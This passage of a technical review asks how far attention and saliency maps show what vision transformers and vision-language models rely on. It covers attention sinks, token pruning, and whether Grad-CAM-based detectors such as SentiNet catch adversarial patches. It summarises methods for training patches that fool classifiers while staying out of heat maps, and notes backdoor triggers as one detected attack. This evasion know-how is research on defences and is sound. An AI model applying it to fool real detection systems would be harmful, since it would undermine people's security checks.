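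Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and several other models. When LLaVA-1.5-7B processes the word "knife" and then "cup", it attends to the relevant object each time, but also to the same few irrelevant patches. These patches can be identified from their hidden states alone, which have extreme values in a few fixed dimensions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same as in the language model it was built from. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink when its value in one of these dimensions is at least 20 times the root-mean-square value of its hidden state.

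Blocking text tokens from attending to the sinks had little effect on the model's performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. The sinks' weighted value vectors were also much smaller than those of other image tokens. By both measures, a large attention weight on the sinks is almost no evidence that they are important.

Kang and colleagues add that the sinks lie mostly in the background, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because most image tokens are in the background too. On the Pascal VOC images, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. On MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

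Averaging attention over many words, as the SAGA attack does, won't remove sinks, because a patch that every word attends to keeps its full weight in the average, while a patch that only "knife" attends to is diluted. SAGA's map still correlated with sensitivity in most layers, so sinks didn't dominate it completely. Removing them first might improve the map and would be easy to test.

### Registers in vision transformers

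The high-norm tokens of vision transformers, described earlier, look similar but can carry useful information. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found them on patches that closely resemble their neighbours. They revealed much less than other tokens about the contents of their own patch, but they held information about the image as a whole. The model appears to reuse redundant patches to store this information.

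Such a token can be important to the model even when the image patch at its position is not. For example, repainting a patch of blank sky might change nothing, while deleting the token at that position in a late layer could remove a summary of the entire image. An attention map drawn over the photograph doesn't show whether the patch or the token matters, and an attacker can change only the pixels.

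*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the high-norm tokens to particular neurons and edits those neurons' activations to remove these outliers without retraining the model. Researchers can then compare attention maps from the same trained network with and without the outliers.

Studies define outliers differently. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines them as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms. A percentage cutoff always yields outliers, even in a model where no token stands out, so the useful evidence is whether those tokens behave differently from the rest.

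### Dropping image tokens

Image tokens account for much of the computation in a vision-language model, so engineers try to discard the unimportant ones. Many methods rank the tokens by attention. Comparing these methods with random dropping tests whether the model relies on the tokens it attends to.

In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which turns each image into 576 tokens. FastV, one of the methods they tested, keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention from the last text token in an early layer. SparseVLM uses attention from selected words and prunes in several layers. The table gives average performance on eight benchmarks, as a percentage of performance with all 576 tokens.

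| Tokens kept | 144 of 576 | 64 of 576 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of neighbouring tokens | 96.4 | 87.6 |
| Random | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| SparseVLM | 93.5 | 87.3 |
| Most attended in each window of the image | 93.2 | 87.2 |
| Most attended overall (FastV) | 89.8 | 78.2 |
| Least attended overall | 70.8 | 61.8 |

Keeping the most-attended tokens works far better than keeping the least-attended ones, so attention does contain information about the tokens. But random selection beats FastV, which selects tokens by attention, by 5 points when 144 tokens are kept and by 11 when 64 are kept. Comparing only high with low attention would not have shown this.

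Ranking tokens individually can be a poor way to choose a set. The two most-attended tokens might both show a cat's left eye, so the second would add little, and a random token from elsewhere in the image would help with more questions. FastV also has a position bias. On 8,910 examples, tokens near the end of the sequence, which come from the bottom of the image, received much more attention and were kept far more often.

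Choosing the most-attended tokens within each window spreads the selection across the image and recovers most of the loss, but it still does slightly worse than random selection. Once the tokens are spread out, attention gives no visible advantage on average.

Random selection looks so good partly because of the benchmarks. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, the model scored 50.0 with all its tokens, 51.6 with 64 random ones and 48.4 with the 64 least-attended ones. A benchmark is a poor test of token selection if the model does almost as well with the least-attended tokens as with the full image.

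Attention helps more when the answer depends on a small detail that the question asks about. On questions about text in photographs, SparseVLM scored 51.8 with 64 tokens, against 48.2 for random selection. Precise localisation is much harder for all the methods. When 78% of the tokens were removed and the model had to draw a box around a described object, random selection kept 23% of the original performance, FastV 19% and SparseVLM 5%.

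### Where random selection catches up

The comparison also depends on the layer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, measured how much a single image token can tell the model at a given layer. They removed all the other image tokens at layer $i$ and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the correct answer with only token $k$ left. They then removed that token too, which gave a probability $p_{\text{text}}$. The token's information is the difference:

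$$I_i(k) = p_k - p_{\text{text}}$$

On 200 examples with LLaVA-1.5-7B, most methods of selecting image tokens kept more information than random selection in layers 1 to 7. The gap narrowed after layer 10, and from layer 14 random selection was the best. By layer 16, the image tokens had almost no information left, and removing all of them hardly changed performance on MME, a broad benchmark. For tasks that involve reading text in images, this point came later, at layer 24. In the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it came at about layer 20 for simpler tasks and layer 27 for reading text.

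Attention weights can't identify useful image tokens in late layers. The text tokens already contain the relevant image information, so no image token is still necessary, however much attention it receives.

A difference in measures may explain why the early-layer results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who found that FastV did worse than random selection even though it prunes early. Wu and colleagues add up the information each token provides on its own, so if ten tokens show the same eye, it is counted ten times. A set of tokens can therefore have a high total and still leave out most of the image. In their tests, selecting tokens for variety kept more information than selecting them by attention.

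They also report that removing the least informative 75% of tokens at layer 10 improved performance on MME by 27.8%. However, the score that decides which tokens to keep uses the correct answer, so this improvement is not a fair measure of how much the discarded tokens interfere.

A layer's attention map can be useful to an attacker even when the model hardly needs the image tokens at that layer. SAGA's sensitivity correlation peaked at layer 17 in LLaVA-7B, close to the point where Wu and colleagues found that image tokens stop affecting simple answers. Attention at that layer may still mark the main object after the model has finished processing it. Such a map could guide an attacker to sensitive pixels without showing what the layer uses.

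More recent studies support the same conclusion. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026) found that selecting tokens by attention and selecting them for variety gave broadly similar accuracy, even though the two methods kept largely different tokens, so neither set can be the only one that works. *Capturing Token Tendencies for Training-Free Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows that attention to the image shifts between layers and between tasks, so a map from one early layer may leave out tokens that matter later.

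Attention's weakness also appears in another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. *S²Prune* (2026), a method that takes the spatial layout of tokens into account, kept 94.6% of the model's performance with 160 of its 729 tokens, while FastV kept 82.4%. Most of the difference came from reading text, where S²Prune scored 41.7 and FastV scored 24.9, compared with 49.7 for the model with all its tokens.

### Changing attention inside the model

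Dropping a token removes its content and its share of the attention together. Interventions on the weights themselves can separate these effects.

Kang and colleagues used attention to find the heads that process the image. They kept the heads that put at least 20% of their weight on image tokens and ranked them by the share of that weight that went to non-sink tokens. Blocking image information in the top heads reduced performance on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, more than blocking it in random heads. Blocking the remaining heads made little difference. So attention helps identify the parts of the model that its answers depend on, once sinks are excluded.

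They then moved attention from the sinks to the other image tokens. In the toy example, sharing 60% of the wall's weight among the others in proportion to their weights would raise the face from 0.15 to 0.36, the body from 0.10 to 0.24 and the grass from 0.05 to 0.12. Doing this in the selected heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 85.9%, and the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended answers, from 31.1 to 33.7. The gains are modest, but scores rose on every model and benchmark they report.

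Doing the same in every head left the model unable to produce answers, and it scored zero on all the benchmarks in that test. This is compatible with the finding that blocking the visual sinks is harmless, because the two interventions send the freed attention to different places. In an example from *VisiPruner* (2025), the visual sinks held 0.053 of the attention. After their removal, 0.051 (about 95% of what they had held) went to sinks in the text, and the tokens with real content kept almost the same weights. Kang and colleagues' intervention also takes weight from the text sinks and moves all of the freed weight to image content. In the toy example, that would more than double the output, from 1.07 to 2.43.

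A model can therefore do without the content of an attention sink but may still rely on the weight placed on it. When a head has no useful information to contribute, it can put its attention on a token with a tiny value vector, which barely affects the rest of the computation. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret BERT's attention to the separator in the same way.

An attacker may not need the exact attention weights either. In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on a vision transformer while randomly dropping some of its attention at each step. The attack still fooled that model at a consistently high rate with up to 40% of the attention dropped. As they dropped more, transfer to other models rose and then fell. Shuffling the attention patterns between heads also tended to improve transfer,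 up to a point.

"Dropping" overstates the intervention, at least as the formula is written. The formula multiplies the chosen match scores by zero before the softmax, and a score of zero still receives some weight. In the earlier softmax example, dropping the face still leaves it with a weight of 0.17, and dropping the grass changes nothing because its score is already zero. Even so, the attack still works despite large random errors in where the surrogate attends. This fits Lovisotto and colleagues' finding that most of an ordinary attack's gradient comes through the values rather than the attention weights.

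## Do heat maps reveal where an adversarial change was made?

A relevance map often highlights a conspicuous adversarial patch. But an attacker can keep a patch out of the map with a modest trade-off, and some patches don't show up even though they weren't designed to evade it. If the perturbation covers the whole image, there is no single location for the map to show. A map also highlights something in every clean image, so a defender needs another test to tell a patch from an ordinary object.

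### Using Grad-CAM to look for patches

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector that combines Grad-CAM with such a test. SentiNet looks for attacks that occupy one small area and work on many different images, as a printed sticker might. It takes four steps for each image:

1. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps the area where the map is above 15% of its peak.
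2. It looks for other classes in segments of the image and subtracts their maps, which gives tighter versions of the area.
3. It pastes the area onto 100 clean images and counts how often the network switches to the suspicious class.
4. It fills the area with noise, pastes it on again, and records the network's confidence.

The fourth step is included because a large area can change predictions just by covering the main object, in which case noise of the same shape would also lower the network's confidence. An adversarial patch changes most predictions, while noise of the same shape has little effect. SentiNet learns the usual range of both numbers from clean images and flags outliers, so it needs no examples of attacks.

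The table gives the percentages of successful attacks that SentiNet caught and of clean images that it let through. In the first two rows, the attacker has tampered with the network beforehand so that a particular pattern triggers a chosen label.

| Attack | Task | Attacks caught | Clean images let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan trigger | Face recognition | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Backdoor | Road signs | 85.0 | 86.9 |
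| Adversarial patch | ImageNet | 98.5 | 95.3 |
| Two adversarial patches | ImageNet | 99.2 | 95.3 |
| Printed patch on video | ImageNet | 93.7 | 90.2 |

These rates describe the whole detector, so they don't show how precisely Grad-CAM located the patch. The digital ImageNet patches also covered about a quarter of the image, which makes them easy to find. The test with two patches gives more direct evidence of location. SentiNet's masks covered substantial parts of both patches in 97.4% of cases. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to a coarser map, with 12 by 12 cells instead of the face network's 16 by 16.

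An attacker who knows about SentiNet could try to keep the patch out of the heat map, but Chou and colleagues found this hard. Noise over the whole image could reproduce a chosen heat map, but noise in one corner produced heat only near that corner. When they altered an existing patch to shrink its heat, it also fooled the network less often. They then optimised patches to fool the network and stay out of the map, testing 40 patches on 100 images each for every weighting of the two goals. At the best weighting, the patches did both only about 10% of the time.

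### Patches trained to stay out of the map

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, found a much milder trade-off. Their attack looks for the patch that minimises

$$\ell_{ce}(\tilde{x};\, t) + \lambda \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patch}} \hat{G}^t_i(\tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the patch, $t$ the target class, and $\hat{G}^t$ the Grad-CAM map for that class, rescaled to sum to one. The first term is the classification loss for the target. The second is the share of the map's heat that falls inside the patch, with a weight $\lambda$. The patch is a square in one corner that covers 8.2% of the image, so a perfectly even map would put 8.2% of its heat there.

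The table compares percentages for ordinary patches and these hidden ones. GAIN is a network trained with object outlines to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate.

| Network and goal | Success, ordinary | Success, hidden | Heat in patch, ordinary | Heat in patch, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, chosen label | 99.98 | 77.88 | 76.26 | 6.80 |
| VGG19, any wrong label | 99.94 | 99.95 | 50.87 | 2.61 |
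| ResNet-34, chosen label | 100.0 | 90.3 | 61.9 | 8.2 |
| DenseNet-121, chosen label | 99.9 | 93.6 | 71.3 | 5.3 |
| GAIN, chosen label | 94.34 | 94.70 | 37.90 | 3.2 |

Most of the ordinary patches attract far more heat than expected for their size, which supports SentiNet's premise. But on the three standard networks, hiding a patch from the heat map lowers the attack's success rate by only 6 to 22 points when it aims for a specific label, and not at all when any wrong label will do.

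These patches only had to work on a single image, which could partly explain the difference from SentiNet's result. But Subramanya and colleagues also trained reusable patches for GAIN, one for each of its 20 classes. None had more than 3.7% of the heat inside it, and 19 of the 20 produced the target class on at least 84% of test images. A patch can therefore be reusable, effective and hidden at the same time, at least on a network with 20 classes instead of 1,000. The 10% that Chou and colleagues reached may reflect their optimisation more than a real limit.

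Subramanya and colleagues did not test their patches against SentiNet, which might still detect a patch with a low share of the heat. SentiNet keeps everything above 15% of the map's peak, so a patch with average heat could fall within the area it tests. A patch with almost no heat might also stand out as a cold spot. To avoid this, they trained a version that encourages heat in the opposite corner. That version still produced the target class on 83.5% of images, with 15.0% of the heat in the patch and 7.6% in the other corner.

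Some patches do not show up on the heat map even though they were not trained to avoid it. The ordinary reusable patch for "bus" contained 0.0% of the heat, yet it made GAIN predict "bus" on 92.6% of test images.

Heat maps also often miss the invisible patches of Dutta and Zhang, although the loss used to make them doesn't include a map. The Grad-CAM peak lay outside the patch on just over half of the images with ResNet-50 and on 72% to 81% with the three other networks. The patch covers only 14% of the image, so a random point would miss it 86% of the time. The peak therefore falls inside the patch more often than chance on every network, but this may overstate how well the map reveals the change. The attack tends to place the patch where the clean image's map is already high, so a peak that never moved would often fall inside it. Measuring how often the clean image's peak lies in the same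 square would show whether this explains the result.

Dutta and Zhang also tested defences that use saliency to find and remove patches. The table gives the percentage of attacks on ResNet-50 that still produced the target label after two of these defences, DW and Jujutsu.

| Attack | DW | Jujutsu |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous reusable patch | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| LaVAN | 54.0 | 0.3 |
| Patch from a generator, blended into the image (GDPA) | 1.3 | 94.0 |
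| PGD inside a square, capped at 16/255 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Invisible patch | 89.8 | 99.8 |

Both defences stop the conspicuous patch almost completely but fail against the least visible one. SentiNet was not among the six defences tested. It would have the further problem that it relies on a patch working on many images, while this attack makes a new patch for each image.

### How a correct map can miss the patch

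Subramanya and colleagues argue that the patch must contain the cause of the wrong prediction, since nothing else in the image changed. They conclude that a heat map that doesn't highlight the patch has failed to show the cause. That is right if the map is meant to show which pixels changed the prediction. But Grad-CAM shows which areas of the patched image support a class, and these can differ from the pixels that changed the prediction.

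Suppose the toy image gives "cat" 3 points of evidence from the face and 2 from the body, and gives "dog" 1 point from the face and 2 from the body. The network answers "cat", by 5 to 3. An attacker alters the wall so that it counts 3 points against "cat", and "dog" wins by 3 to 2. The map for "dog" still shows 1, 2, 0, 0, because the wall doesn't affect the "dog" score. The map for "cat" still shows 3, 2, 0, 0, because Grad-CAM sets negative evidence to zero. Both maps are correct by Grad-CAM's definition, and neither shows the attack.

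An attack that succeeds with any wrong label can work entirely in this way, which may be why hiding such a patch did not make the attack less successful. A targeted attack usually has to add evidence for its target class, which is harder to hide.

Convolution can also obscure where a patch was placed. Each cell in a late layer responds to a large part of the image, so a patch can create evidence in cells outside it. Grad-CAM draws the heat at the cell's position, even if the information came from elsewhere in the image. Attention maps over hidden states have a similar limitation.

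### Different attacks change the map differently

When a perturbation covers every pixel, a defender could still hope that the heat map changes in a recognisable way. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compared PGD with an attack that makes large changes to only a few pixels, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

PGD badly distorted the Grad-CAM map for the true class, while the map for the predicted class stayed in the same region even though that class was now wrong. The few-pixel attack left the true class's map mostly intact but moved the wrong class's map either towards the altered pixels or away from them. A defender who expects heat on the altered pixels would therefore miss some of these attacks as well.

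This evidence consists of example images without measurements, and a larger test only partly supports it. Subramanya and colleagues used the original class's Grad-CAM map to draw a box around the object in each of 5,000 ImageNet images. The box was wrong for 66.7% of clean images and 67.7% of images attacked with PGD, so the attack hardly affected this use of the map. About 77% of the heat stayed in place. Adding a map term to the attack raised the error to 76.0%.

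Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, measured how much the heat map shifted on 38,245 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 classified correctly. They attacked each image with one gradient step towards its least likely label, then compared the five hottest of the map's 64 cells before and after the attack. They calculated overlap as the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.393 when the attack succeeded and 0.574 when it failed.

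An overlap of 0.393 means that about 2.8 of the five hottest cells stayed the same, and 0.574 means about 3.6. Two random sets of five would share only 0.4 cells on average. Even successful attacks therefore left much of the map in place, and they differed from failed attacks by less than one cell. With repeated attacks, the overlap for successful ones fell from 0.451 after one round to 0.209 after three, but by then the images were visibly different.

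Wu, Sang and colleagues suggest that the attack misleads the network by scattering its attention, but their measurements can't establish this. If each map explains the predicted class, the map may shift just because a successful attack changes that class. Comparing the clean image's maps for the original class and the new one would show how much of the shift the change of class accounts for.

Other attacks can succeed with almost no shift in the heat map. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compared Grad-CAM maps before and after four attacks on two ResNets and a Swin transformer. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, fooled the networks every time. For many images, the maps after the attack were very similar to the clean ones, though for others they shifted a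 good deal. This fits poorly with the paper's proposed definition, in which an adversarial example has a different attention map from its clean counterpart.

No single change in the heat map marks an attack, because the change depends on the class the map explains, the perturbation budget, how far past the decision boundary the attack goes, and whether the attacker included the map in the loss. In practice, a defender also sees only the image that arrives, so they have no map of the clean original to compare with.

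### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A defender should confirm that a heat map depends on the network and not just the picture before using it to look for an attack. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network.

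Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores changed almost at once, but the bird in the test photograph was still recognisable in its maps after several blocks had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which looks plausible without using a model.

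This weakens part of the evidence from Kotyan and Vargas. Besides Grad-CAM, they used saliency maps computed with Guided Backpropagation, and they concluded from the saliency maps that PGD diffuses the network's attention. Those maps may mostly reflect the edges in the picture, which PGD also alters.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that layer-wise relevance propagation also kept the outline of a bird after several blocks were randomised, while a modified version removed much of it. The AoA attack uses a different modification, so neither result applies to it directly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the same test on HiT, an interpretable transformer, and found that its maps changed substantially when all its blocks had random weights.

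Passing the weight-randomization test is a minimum requirement, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Grad-CAM passes and can still miss a patch. The result also depends on how the maps are compared. Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps on Inception-v3, measured by structural similarity (SSIM), stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed. Two coarse, smooth maps can apparently score well on SSIM even when they come from very different networks. Lorenz and colleagues also used SSIM, but they measured pixel-by-pixel differences between maps as well.

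### Different maps for the same prediction

Some heat maps change so easily that a shift is poor evidence of an attack. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small perturbations that change the map without changing the predicted label. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the map's focus had moved to a cloud above the truck.

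Their baseline, which is more relevant here, moved every pixel value up or down at random by 8 grey levels and wasn't designed to affect the map. On 512 ImageNet images, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of relevance propagation). The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so the instability is mainly in which individual pixels rank highest. A study of map shift should therefore include random noise of the same size as the attack. The main results don't cover Grad-CAM, whose coarse cells may be steadier.

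For maps based on gradients, the cause is curvature. If $S$ is the class score and $\delta$ a small perturbation, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the map never changes. In a deep network the gradient can turn sharply over a short distance. On CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the direction that changes the map fastest can be at right angles to the one that changes the class score fastest. An attacker can then alter one without much effect on the other.

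They don't conclude that the maps are wrong. A gradient map measures how the score responds to tiny changes in one image, and it may be correct for both the original and the perturbed image. Subramanya and colleagues add that a perturbation could create stronger evidence for the same label elsewhere in the image, in which case the map should move.

### What a relevance score can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. A linear method scores each feature separately when the model is a sum of separate functions of the features. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or plain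 gradients.

A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose the input is a grey value of 100 and the baseline is black (0). A complete method must attribute the whole difference in output between these two values to that input, because it is the only feature.

- Model A's output rises from 0 to 5 as the grey value goes from 0 to 50, and then stays at 5. The score is 5, but small changes around 100 do nothing.
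- Model B's output also rises to 5 at a value of 50, but then falls back to 0 at 100. The score is 0, but darkening the input by 16 grey levels raises the output by 1.6.

The score covers the whole range from black to 100, while an attacker cares about the model's behaviour near 100. More generally, the theorem shows that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. A test that uses only the score therefore can't guarantee a detection rate above its worst-case false-alarm rate, which is no better than guessing.

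The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, and that the possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions. The result can fail without the last assumption, because these methods work well on linear models.

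The theorem describes a worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real ones. On images, they tested whether the scores could predict how the output responds when a single pixel changes by up to 10% of its range. All the methods performed close to random guessing, including plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover. But one pixel has very little influence on most predictions, and a patch contains thousands of pixels, so this experiment doesn't show that a map can't find a patch.

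*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a partial solution by scoring groups of features instead of single features. It proves that single-feature scores can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed. Group scores also suit adversarial patches, because a patch's pixels jointly affect the model's output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the model's output. A defender could cover one area of the image at a time and check whether the prediction changes. If the cover hides the whole patch, the attack stops working because the rest of the image is clean. Even a small moving cover is harder to evade than Grad-CAM. On GAIN, the patches that Subramanya and colleagues had hidden from Grad-CAM still held 31.6% of the heat in a map made with a small moving cover, down from 80.4% for ordinary patches.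 Covering a real object can also change the prediction, so SentiNet pastes the suspicious area onto other images before classifying it as an attack.
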